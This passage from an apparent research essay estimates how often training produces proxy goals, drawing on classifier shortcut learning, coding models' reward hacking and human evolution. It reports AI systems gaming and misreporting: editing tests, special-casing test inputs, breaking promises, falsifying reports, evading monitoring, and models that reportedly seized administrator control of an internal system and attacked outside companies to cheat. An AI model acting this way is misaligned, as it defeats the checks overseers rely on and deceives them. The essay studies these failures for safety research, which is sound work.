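These reviews measure lost performance, which can happen without shortcut learning. A model can do worse at a new hospital because the scanners, patients or labelling standards differ. A model can also rely on a shortcut without losing performance. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier could learn to detect the tube and do well at every hospital, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. *Mask of Truth* describes a similar difficulty. When researchers hid parts of chest X-rays, the models' scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts. The scores in glaucoma detection showed no sign of them, but the researchers caution that shortcuts can be hidden in such cases. The share of algorithms that lose performance could therefore be higher or lower than the share that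 use shortcuts.

### Whether a classifier's error is evidence about goals

The case for including classifiers is that they seem to learn proxies by the same mechanism as agents do. A classifier that identifies stars by their location and a mouse that goes to the corner of a maze both learned from data that fit more than one rule, and inductive biases determined which rule they learned. Geirhos and colleagues write that the networks do generalize, but not "in the intended direction", which is very close to the idea of goal misgeneralization. They also count reward hacking as shortcut learning, and mention a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Langosco and colleagues cite the Geirhos article when explaining why proxies may be easier to learn than the intended goal.

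A classifier doesn't plan. It outputs a label and stops, so there is no path through an environment to which we could apply the agents-and-devices test. Langosco and colleagues note that failures of capability and failures of goals are hard to disentangle in supervised learning, where systems learn from labelled examples. They argue that the distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to the reward function. We can watch the CoinRun agent dodge enemies on its way to the wrong place. But when the pneumonia network gives a wrong answer, "it was tracking the hospital" and "it was bad at spotting pneumonia" describe that answer about equally well.

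Geirhos and colleagues recall rats that seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. They recommend never crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its behaviour. This supports the objection, because by the same reasoning we shouldn't credit a classifier with a goal when its use of a feature explains everything it does. Sceptics could say the same of some of the game-playing agents.

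Researchers can still get some evidence on this distinction for classifiers by checking Shah and colleagues' condition that the system must be capable of the intended task, perhaps after quick tuning. Ravuru and Srivastava froze all of a BERT toxicity classifier except its final layer, then retrained that layer on comments balanced to break the shortcuts. Accuracy on the group of comments it had classified least accurately rose from 59% to 72%. Much of the information needed for better answers was already in the network but had been given too little weight, so this classifier looks more like a system with a misdirected ability. Retraining the final layer did not help the inference classifier with word overlap, perhaps because the network lacked the ability in a usable form, so that classifier looks more like one that never learned the task.

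Even the toxicity classifier has nothing like the persistence that makes a proxy goal worrying. I therefore treat classifiers as evidence about which rule training tends to pick when several fit the data, and as very weak evidence about whether an agent will pursue a proxy goal over many steps and despite obstacles.

Some classifiers are more directly relevant to the target system because developers use them to produce rewards. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and its scores are then used to train a language model. Ravuru and Srivastava found many surface cues, including length and formatting, in a benchmark of such preferences. On safety questions, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted which answer counted as better. They did not test whether any reward model uses these cues. If one does, its shortcut makes the language model's reward misspecified,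 and the case is relevant without any analogy between classifiers and agents.

### What classifiers do to the count

Langosco and colleagues found proxies in all four of their game settings. If we add the 86 radiology algorithms and, very crudely, treat a loss of at least 0.10 as a sign of a proxy, the rate falls from 100% to 28% (25 of 90). The rate is 51% if a loss of 0.05 is enough, and 82% if any loss counts. The cut-off now matters far more than the game results, because classifiers make up 86 of the 90 cases. Adding the ImageNet classes instead gives 24% (237 of 1,004), and the games hardly affect that rate.

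All these figures depend on counting the classifiers that worked, because a sample of only famous failures like the cow detector would give a failure rate of 100%. Successes are not hard to find. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan classifier whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital, along with a voice classifier whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, only 31% of the studies used external validation, so we don't know how the classifiers in the rest would have done on outside data.

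The radiology reviews at least drew on systematic searches and included good results, whereas Langosco and colleagues built their games to produce failures. A pooled rate would describe neither set of studies, so it is better to report the rates separately.

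## Language models that exploit their scoring

Companies train language models to write software by giving them huge numbers of tasks that a computer can score. A typical task includes a copy of a real software project, a description of a bug, and some tests that fail until the bug is fixed. The model changes the code, a program runs the tests, and the model earns a reward if they pass. Nobody has to read the result, so this kind of reinforcement learning is easy to run at a large scale.

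The developers want a working fix, and passing the tests is only a sign of one. A model can also pass by editing the tests, by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or sometimes by looking up the answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) explains that people usually build these tasks by copying a project's whole history and rewinding it to before the fix, and that careless rewinding leaves the fix in the copy. When Gui removed the later history from a set of hard tasks, nearly every model tested still looked for the answer.

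Measured rates of reward hacking vary enormously, and it isn't obvious whether these models belong in the same class as the CoinRun agent.

### One model, very different rates

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported how often OpenAI's o3 model reward hacked on two sets of tasks. It did so in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks (cited in Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in RE-Bench.

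*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports an even larger gap. The researchers altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. The prompt told models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on bugs in real software projects but 2.9% of those based on self-contained programming problems, though it also had more tools in the first set. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any string.

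The wording of the prompt strongly affected cheating on the self-contained problems. In a version where the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one. The loosest prompt told models to "pass all tests", so some of this cheating could be an attempt to follow instructions. But that doesn't explain every case. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR experiment with a cheating rate of 80% under the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. The paper is an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI.

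Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling reward-hacking cases into one rate, and recommends reporting, among other things, whether the model could inspect the tests and whether its behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole. Most of these figures estimate the chance that a model exploits a loophole when it has one. ImpossibleBench also removes the legitimate way to pass, so its 76% is weak evidence of how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work.

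Comparisons between closely related models are easier to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its scoring in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the second stage of the target's training matters more than the first for this kind of failure.

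### The trend between generations

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI audited 3,810 attempts that had passed their benchmarks. They used language models as judges and counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent knowingly exploited the evaluation in a way that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. These judgements are difficult. Two of the researchers disagreed on eight of the 39 attempts they sorted into legitimate passes, violations and other undeserved passes.

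On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software bugs, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software.

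Part of the fall comes from Luo and colleagues counting only the tasks that a model passed. When a model stops cheating on a task it can't otherwise solve, that task drops out of the denominator. This effect seems small, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. A bigger problem is that the models did not all have the same access to the internet and to each project's history. Most of the fall was in the use of project history to find answers, and Luo and colleagues decline to attribute it to better alignment.

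Studies also differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, but that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor found cheating rose with capability except among GPT models, and that it fell with capability on another benchmark, SpecBench.

This makes the class awkward to use. A base rate is useful when the process that produces the cases is fairly stable, as it is for house fires. The SWE-Bench Pro figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, used as base rates for each company's next release, would have been wrong by more than 60 percentage points in both cases.

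### Failure by one standard, success by another

The CoinRun agent was trained on a correct reward but learned something else. A coding model that edits its tests may have learned exactly what its reward favoured, but the reward was wrong. So the number of proxy goals we count can depend on whether we compare what each system learned with what its designers wanted or with what training rewarded.

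| What the system does | Meets the intended goal? | Scores well on the training objective? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent runs past the moved coin | No | No |
| CoinRun agent finds the moved coin | Yes | Yes |
| Coding model edits the tests to pass | No | Yes |
| Coding model reports that the tests are impossible | Yes | No |

Suppose someone adds ten language models caught editing their tests to Langosco and colleagues' four game settings, all of which produced a proxy goal. All 14 cases are failures if the standard is what the designers intended, for a rate of 100%. Only the four games are failures if the standard is the training objective, and the rate is 29%. If the ten models had instead reported that the tests were impossible, the two rates would swap, because the models would have done what the designers wanted but failed the training objective.

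METR encountered a version of this problem when it tried to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. It estimates how long skilled humans would take on tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the resulting range as 11.3 to more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these values reliable.

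Which standard to use depends on the question. An estimate of the total chance of a proxy goal should judge models by what their developers intended, so it should count reward hackers as failures. If the question is only whether a *correct* reward would be enough, reward hackers are, if anything, encouraging, because training taught them what it rewarded. But the record of coding tasks with exploitable scoring gives little reason to expect that future rewards will be correct.

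The line between a bad reward and bad generalization is less clear than the table suggests. Gui argues that models learned to hunt for answers in training environments that leaked them, which would make this reward misspecification. But the models kept hunting in an environment that had no answers to find, and ImpossibleBench gave its models no training reward for passing. The behaviour outlasted the conditions that produced it, as when the mouse kept going to the corner after the cheese had moved. If the training environments had no such leaks, the behaviour would be goal misgeneralization from the start, but outsiders can rarely check because they rarely see those environments.

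### A coding habit or a general goal

A model could learn to skip difficult tests without caring about scores in any other setting. It would then have a bad habit rather than anything like the goal that people worry about in the target system. Some of the evidence from ImpossibleBench fits this picture. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. A system determined to get a passing score would presumably have ignored the exit. (Claude Opus 4.1 mostly did.)

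Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to test for a broader tendency, reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its outputs. They present the grader's judgement as another proxy, alongside the CoinRun agent's running to the right and the pneumonia network's use of the hospital.

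The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader prefers a compact way of building lists in code while users prefer explicit loops. The other set reverses these preferences. If R is how often the model then writes the compact form, its preference for the grader is

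R(grader wants compact, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want compact)

If the rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. It matters that the grader's and users' preferences conflict, because a helpful model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

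Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could not finish the task without it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, a late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted, it did so 9% of the time. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

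They then looked at two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to pass coding tests by altering the tests. On a question of coding style unrelated to altering tests, this training raised the gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. So learning one kind of hack seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general, although the effect was much weaker in the second.

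This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something more like a goal than a habit, but it has limits. The o3 result comes from one training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The tasks were mostly short, and training on false documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain range of situations, since a model might follow the grader in coding tasks and the user in ordinary conversation.

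If the result generalizes, the remedy that worked in the games won't work here. A small share of levels with a displaced coin was enough to correct the CoinRun agent, because running right didn't earn the reward in those levels. But a model that does what the grader rewards will earn the reward in every training task, however varied the training, so the share of distinguishing levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems is always zero. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that broader training may not remove reward-seeking.

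According to Rogero's summary of a related finding that Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. An average over all of the model's conversations could therefore look reassuring even if the model still behaved badly in agentic work, which is what the target system will mostly do.

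Anthropic also found that telling a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Nobody fully understands why, and later work found gaps in the method. But if it works, how much wider misbehaviour results from hacking depends partly on whether the model has learned to treat hacking as a violation or as something its developers allow. Two models that hack equally often could then provide very different evidence about goals.

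It is also unclear what safety training does to a general pursuit of reward. A discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* raises the possibility that such training only masks it, and that more reinforcement learning would bring it back. According to the same page, reviewers confirmed "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how one is being assessed, in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That rate is very low, but a model that metagames mainly when it is stuck or expects a grade could do so often in those situations and still rarely across all its conversations.

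### Whether today's models should be the whole class

There is a strong case for using only current language models as the reference class. They go through the same two stages of training as the target system and, unlike a classifier, act over many steps. Researchers can also observe them in very large numbers and under varied conditions.

However, the number of observations is misleading because, like repeated runs of one game, they aren't independent. Only a few companies train the leading models, and successive models inherit traits from earlier ones. Rogero describes how OpenAI tried to give its models a "nerdy" personality using a reward model that unintentionally scored mentions of goblins and similar creatures highly. The trained models learned to mention such creatures, OpenAI used some of their outputs to train newer models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning them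 excessively. These versions are closer to one case of a proxy than to several independent cases.

A deeper objection is that present models have not faced the conditions most likely to produce dangerous goals. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, now leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but argues that this is weak evidence about later ones.

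Humans can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they will lose that check when models do things too complex for them to understand. The misaligned models seen so far have also been easy to catch, often because they wrote down their bad reasoning. More capable models may be better at hiding it.

Hubinger's third reason concerns training on tasks that require influencing the world over long periods, such as running a business. Companies have done little of this training so far. Gathering resources and influence helps an agent succeed at such tasks, and enough of this training might produce an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training to keep its goals, and rewards based on outcomes would then put no pressure on those goals to change. Hubinger thinks that reinforcement learning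 on present models still largely brings out characters that the pretrained model could already portray.

If this is right, counting present failures is a bit like testing the CoinRun agent only in levels where the coin is at the end. We would have plenty of data, but only from situations where the worrying goal and the harmless one lead to the same behavior. The argument gives a mechanism for the later failures but doesn't show that they will happen, since each step of the mechanism could fail.

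Other researchers interpret the same record more hopefully. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, argues that pretraining on human text gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency finds current models more aligned than he expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood says basic methods for using AI to oversee AI have worked better than he expected.

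The point about human values matters because prominent researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn them. But a model can understand a value without acting on it. In one transcript from the promise experiment, the late o3 snapshot recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned about how its answer would be graded, called its own plan deception, and broke the promise.

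Garriga-Alonso also argues that because progress has been smooth, developers can fail many times, learn from each failure and still be fine. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, similarly says that the company can develop its safeguards step by step along with its models. For a base rate, this implies that each generation of models is a good guide to the next and that developers will fix the problems they find. The sharp fall in violations in the newest models fits this view if better training caused it. The earlier jump from 24% to 73% is harder to reconcile with smooth progress, at least for this behaviour.

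Iteration also depends on noticing failures in time. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months in 2026 before a crash in July revealed it. The models first used the system to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI patched the system and continued training, but the models found another way in. They then attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. These events happened after Hubinger wrote, and they weaken his claim that current failures are easy to detect. They are also hard to describe as a narrow coding habit, since the models persisted through several obstacles and across different systems.

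Both camps accept that present models are informative about systems much like them, but they disagree about how quickly that information goes out of date. Transformer also quotes Leike saying that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, and Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once they are.

If the target system is one or two generations away and will be trained mostly on today's kinds of scored tasks, current language models should probably get most of the weight in the estimate. That estimate would judge failures by what the developers intended and use separate rates for coding agents and ordinary chat. For a system trained for months on running companies, language models are still the closest comparison available, but nobody has yet observed that kind of training, which matters most here.

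## Natural selection and human motives

Natural selection has produced agents that plan decades ahead and know that they evolved. It selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, yet people pursue food, sex, status and love, and they use contraception. Many who expect AI to learn proxy goals use this as their central example.

### The argument from evolution

The biological half of the argument is fairly standard. The LessWrong wiki page *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Selection changes which traits are common in the next generation, but it can't adjust what one individual does in one unusual situation.

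Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with taste buds in his essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a taste for them kept people alive. Today calories are so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, but ice cream still tastes wonderful. Bread lacks nutrients that our ancestors reliably got from leaves and nuts, but this doesn't make it taste worse.

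Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* applies the idea to AI. Its sixteenth point is that training hard on an exact objective doesn't create a system that represents this objective internally and keeps pursuing it in new situations. Yudkowsky says this happened in the only case we know about, human evolution. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares adds that humans can now work out how eating and sex affect their fitness, but they didn't start doing either for that reason, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

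The fullest version comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask why squirrels hoard nuts. A squirrel could in principle want to pass on its genes and store food as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring. But that takes a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter before they had anything like one. An urge to bury nuts was much easier for selection to produce. The urge is also crude, as a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover 70% or more of the nuts they hide. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore leaks that experimenters have made visible but silent.

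Yudkowsky and Soares say that human desires arose in the same way, and that some are proxies for proxies. Sweetness was correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with having surviving children. Both links weakened once people could manufacture food. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's numbers to improve its score, similarly picks up whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour. They suggest that chatbots flatter people because training often rewarded flattery, which left the models with something like a basic urge to flatter.

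### How far people fall short

Contraception shows that people can separate sex from reproduction, but it doesn't show how much fitness they lose by doing so. Biologists have tested whether small families might even be the best strategy in the long run, which could be true if the children do so well that they leave more descendants.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed 13,672 people who were born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, along with all their descendants up to 2009. They estimated each person's long-term fitness as

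F = Σ r_i v_i

where the sum covers all living descendants. The relatedness r_i is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild, 1/8 for a great-grandchild and so on, and v_i is the number of further children that the descendant can expect to have at Swedish birth and death rates. Suppose a woman has a daughter past childbearing age, two grandchildren who can each expect one more child, and a baby great-grandchild who can expect 1.8. Her fitness is 0 + 2 × 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1.8, or about 0.73.

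Fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children and didn't level off even in the largest families. If small families eventually led to more descendants, fitness would have peaked at some moderate number of children. The average person in the group had only 1.7. Growing up in a small family brought better school marks, more university education and higher incomes, and some of these advantages lasted for generations, but they didn't lead to more descendants.

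*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that supports the same conclusion. According to Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), men there who had more than 12 children had the most grandchildren, while the most common number of children was two. Children from large families earned less but were no less fertile.

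Things seem to have been different before industrialization. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) reports a trade-off among Finnish women of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries between how many children they had and how well those children survived and reproduced. Goodman and colleagues cite this, along with other findings, as some evidence that people in traditional societies had close to the best number of children for their circumstances. The drives may therefore have worked reasonably well where they evolved and gone wrong later, as the comparison with goal misgeneralization requires.

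Kaplan and colleagues propose that foragers who sought resources had more children without having to aim for that, because nearly all of their wealth was food and better-fed women conceived sooner. In their account, money broke this link because the body does not adjust fertility to income as it does to food. People also evolved to invest in their children's skills, and modern employers pay so well for education that parents keep investing more in fewer children. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, high school dropouts averaged 2.77 children and those with graduate degrees averaged 1.43.

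The old link between men's wealth and their number of children may partly survive. The sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft finds that men with more wealth and income have more children than other men, even in countries with very low fertility. Because fitness is relative, these men could still be increasing their genetic share even if their families are small by historical standards. Kaplan and Lancaster report that higher earners in modern societies have no more children than others, and sometimes fewer. Hopcroft argues that researchers must study men and women separately to see the pattern.

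None of these studies measures motives directly. A couple with two children may have wanted two. They may have wanted four but started too late, which Kaplan and colleagues think is common among educated people. Or they may want as many descendants as possible and wrongly believe that a small family will achieve this. The couple clearly has a goal other than maximizing descendants only in the first case, since in the others they failed to carry out a plan. But Kaplan and colleagues also say that many people now aim for two children, which is hard to explain if those people are trying to maximize descendants.

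Biologists mostly accept the conclusion about motives on other grounds. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, describe a long dispute between evolutionary psychologists, who study the mechanisms behind behaviour, and behavioural ecologists, who measure its results. Most people on both sides agree that organisms have no general mechanism for maximizing fitness. People don't, and couldn't, plan their families by looking five generations ahead. Stulp and colleagues still want researchers to count children, because otherwise the claim that modern behaviour lowers fitness is only an assumption. They warn that the count can mislead when a population is growing or shrinking, because the timing of births then also matters.

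People have far fewer children than they could, but they don't ignore reproduction either. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says humans produce far more babies than chance would predict, but far fewer than the optimum. Whether that counts as failure depends on where the cut-off is set, as it does for a game-playing agent that finds the displaced coin half the time.

### Whether selection has an objective at all

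Critics object that evolution has no goal that humans could have abandoned. They say "fitness" only measures how well traits are spreading in a given environment. Selection favours thick fur in the cold but thin fur in the heat, and favours toxin-producing bacteria in some conditions but not others. If the favoured traits keep changing with the environment, the critics argue, we can't say that human motives have drifted away from a fixed target.

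Proponents already accept that evolution has no intentions. The current LessWrong entry on *adaptation executors*, which Yudkowsky helped write, calls it "just a historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce". They reply that fur gets thicker or thinner depending on which helps animals survive and breed, so reproduction always determines which changes last. Similarly, when a Go program trains against copies of itself, a trick wins games until its opponents learn to counter it, but winning remains the objective.

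Some critics answer that the bacteria are more like a Go program that gets rewarded for winning and later for losing. This doesn't seem right, because making a toxin is a tactic. The population stops making it in the second environment because the bacteria that don't make it leave more descendants there.

The more important disagreement is about how much the argument is meant to prove. In the weak version, a drive can persist in an environment where it no longer serves the objective that produced it, which even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts. In the strong version, such drives will usually take a capable system so far from that objective that its behaviour becomes unrecognizable.

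Defenders of the strong version point out that drives differ in how much behaviour they fix in advance. The drive to blink leaves nothing to work out, but curiosity and the fear of death leave nearly everything to reasoning, so they can lead to completely new behaviour when people learn something new. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, yet the motives that led people to eradicate smallpox had been there all along. Critics reply that an ancient Babylonian would have understood those motives, so humans haven't changed as much as the strong version implies. Both points seem correct, and together they describe a worrying possibility for an AI, in which a proxy goal stays the same while the actions it leads to become unpredictable. But neither point shows how often training produces such a goal.

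Because evolution has no designer, we can compare human motives only with the training objective, not with what a designer intended. To include humans in an estimate of the *total* chance of a proxy goal, we have to imagine a designer who wanted genetic fitness and specified it perfectly. The human case then gives no evidence about how often real designers specify the wrong reward.

### A goal that nobody could have had

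Another objection is that selection had no opportunity to make humans care about genetic fitness. Selection favours some variants over others, but our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so there was no variation in how much they cared about it. Hubinger and colleagues made an earlier form of this point in 2019. They argued that for humans to pursue fitness, our DNA would have had to build in a model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness, because nothing early humans saw or heard could have taught them about it. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they relate directly to what the senses detect.

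If humans learned proxies because the real objective was unavailable to them, they had a handicap that the target system doesn't have, since it will start reinforcement learning already knowing a lot about what people want. This difference is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put the two in the same reference class.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of the premise, since the squirrel story depends on drives arising before understanding. They think an AI could easily go through a similar stage and keep the shallow drives it picked up. This is less plausible for a system that learns its concepts first and is rewarded for finishing tasks afterwards. Their stronger reply is that training data may fit "do what is really helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" equally well, and a system that understands both ideas could still learn to pursue the second.

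The objection may also depend on describing fitness in an unnecessarily technical way. Our ancestors didn't know about genes, but they knew about children and grandchildren, and a strong desire for many surviving grandchildren would have come fairly close to what selection favoured. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the related argument, for a different purpose, that selection favours the spread of traits rather than of DNA molecules. Otherwise, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their genome, which would take almost no resources. On this account, people who want children like themselves already want roughly what selection favours.

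If so, a usable concept was available and selection attached some motivation to it, which makes humans look less like a total failure. But the proponents still need to explain why this motive so often loses to ambition or comfort. Perhaps people with a stronger urge to reproduce would have neglected other things that kept their children alive, though nobody has shown whether that is true.

### Genes build a learner

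Even where a concept is available, genes can't place a value in an adult's mind directly. They build a brain with a way of learning and with circuitry that makes some experiences rewarding. The person then acquires values from experience. Critics conclude that evolution tells us nothing further about someone's values once we know these nearer causes. If V stands for the person's values, L for the learning process, R for the reward circuitry, E for the person's experiences and S for the history of selection, then

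P(V | L, R, E, S) = P(V | L, R, E)

Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network that makes the decisions. If a specific situation comes up in training, gradient descent can also correct what the system does in it, which Tooby and Cosmides say selection cannot do. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that the proper equivalent of evolution would be choosing only a network's architecture and training settings, and then expecting every system built that way to want the same abstract thing whatever it experienced. No AI company attempts this. Selection's failure at this much harder task is therefore only weak evidence that developers will fail at theirs.

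*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes many of the same differences but draws a gloomier conclusion. Everything that selection encoded about building a human had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection could add only a few bits in each generation. Gradient descent calculates, for every batch of text, how a small change to each of billions or trillions of numbers would affect the result.

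Yudkowsky and Soares think the small genome is part of the reason that people can be honest and kind. Our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good friends, and the simplest way to achieve that was to make them actually good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Because a large network has room for one, gradient descent could produce a system that behaves honestly wherever training tests for honesty but has no general attachment to it. They add that most other species that evolved didn't turn out like us. Male lions, for example, routinely kill the cubs of other males.

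This account makes it less likely that an AI would acquire human values the same way humans did. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI would learn its developers' goal, because a network with room for many separate habits also has room for an accurate understanding of what people want. The account also makes human evolution a less useful guide to how often AI training produces proxy goals. If human proxy goals arose because the genome can pass on only limited information, and AI training has no such bottleneck, then any proxy goals in AI would arise through a different mechanism.

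### Success by headcount

Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts that people don't consciously maximize their fitness but denies that this matters. Cannell estimates that humans have exceeded the fitness of a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. If intelligence regularly caused species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of civilizations that died out this way, but we haven't found any. Cannell also argues that some people, such as nobles obsessed with their bloodlines, deliberately pursue something like fitness, and that their genes would spread if the other drives toward reproduction stopped working.

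The main response in the comments is that selection favours genes that increase their *share* of the population, not their number of copies, and the two can conflict. A gene could help its carriers but harm the species as it spreads. Suppose that while the gene is rare, females without it raise 2 surviving young each and carriers raise 2.2. As it becomes common, everyone raises fewer, until all females carry the gene and each raises 1.6. If carriers stay ahead at every stage, the gene reaches a share of 100%, and the species shrinks towards extinction. Selection would also eliminate a gene with the opposite effects, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

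Cannell replies that selection also operates between groups and species, which limits such genes. The commenter answers that selection at those levels is far weaker. He also objects that Cannell picked an extreme outcome and declared afterwards that it was the target. The choice of measure can produce strange results. For example, another commenter prefers total body mass, and by that measure cattle are more successful than humans.

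Whichever measure is right, population size doesn't show whether people have a proxy goal. For most of history, pursuing food and sex led to children, so we would expect the population to grow whether people wanted descendants or only wanted food and sex. These motives lead to different behavior when people can have food and sex without having children, and the fertility studies show what many people choose in that situation. Cannell's argument is better evidence about how much harm a proxy does, since a species can pursue proxies for a very long time and still do extremely well by the original objective.

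The argument also implies that selection may still be changing human motives. When sex reliably led to children, selection only weakly favoured people who wanted children for their own sake. Contraception separates the two, as scattering the coins separated the coin from the end of the level in CoinRun, so people who want children now have more of them than people who only want sex. If that difference in motives is partly genetic, the proxy should slowly weaken. Cannell notes that people have had some forms of contraception for thousands of years, so the process may have begun long ago. Developers can retrain a model much faster than this, provided they notice the problem and the model doesn't prevent the retraining.

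### One case or millions

How much evidence evolution provides depends on how we define the reference class. If the class is "processes that have produced general intelligence", evolution is the only case, and it produced proxy goals, so the base rate is 100% from a sample of one. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution would almost certainly turn out differently if it ran again from around the stage of jellyfish. They presumably expect each run to produce different proxy goals, but nobody can rerun evolution to check.

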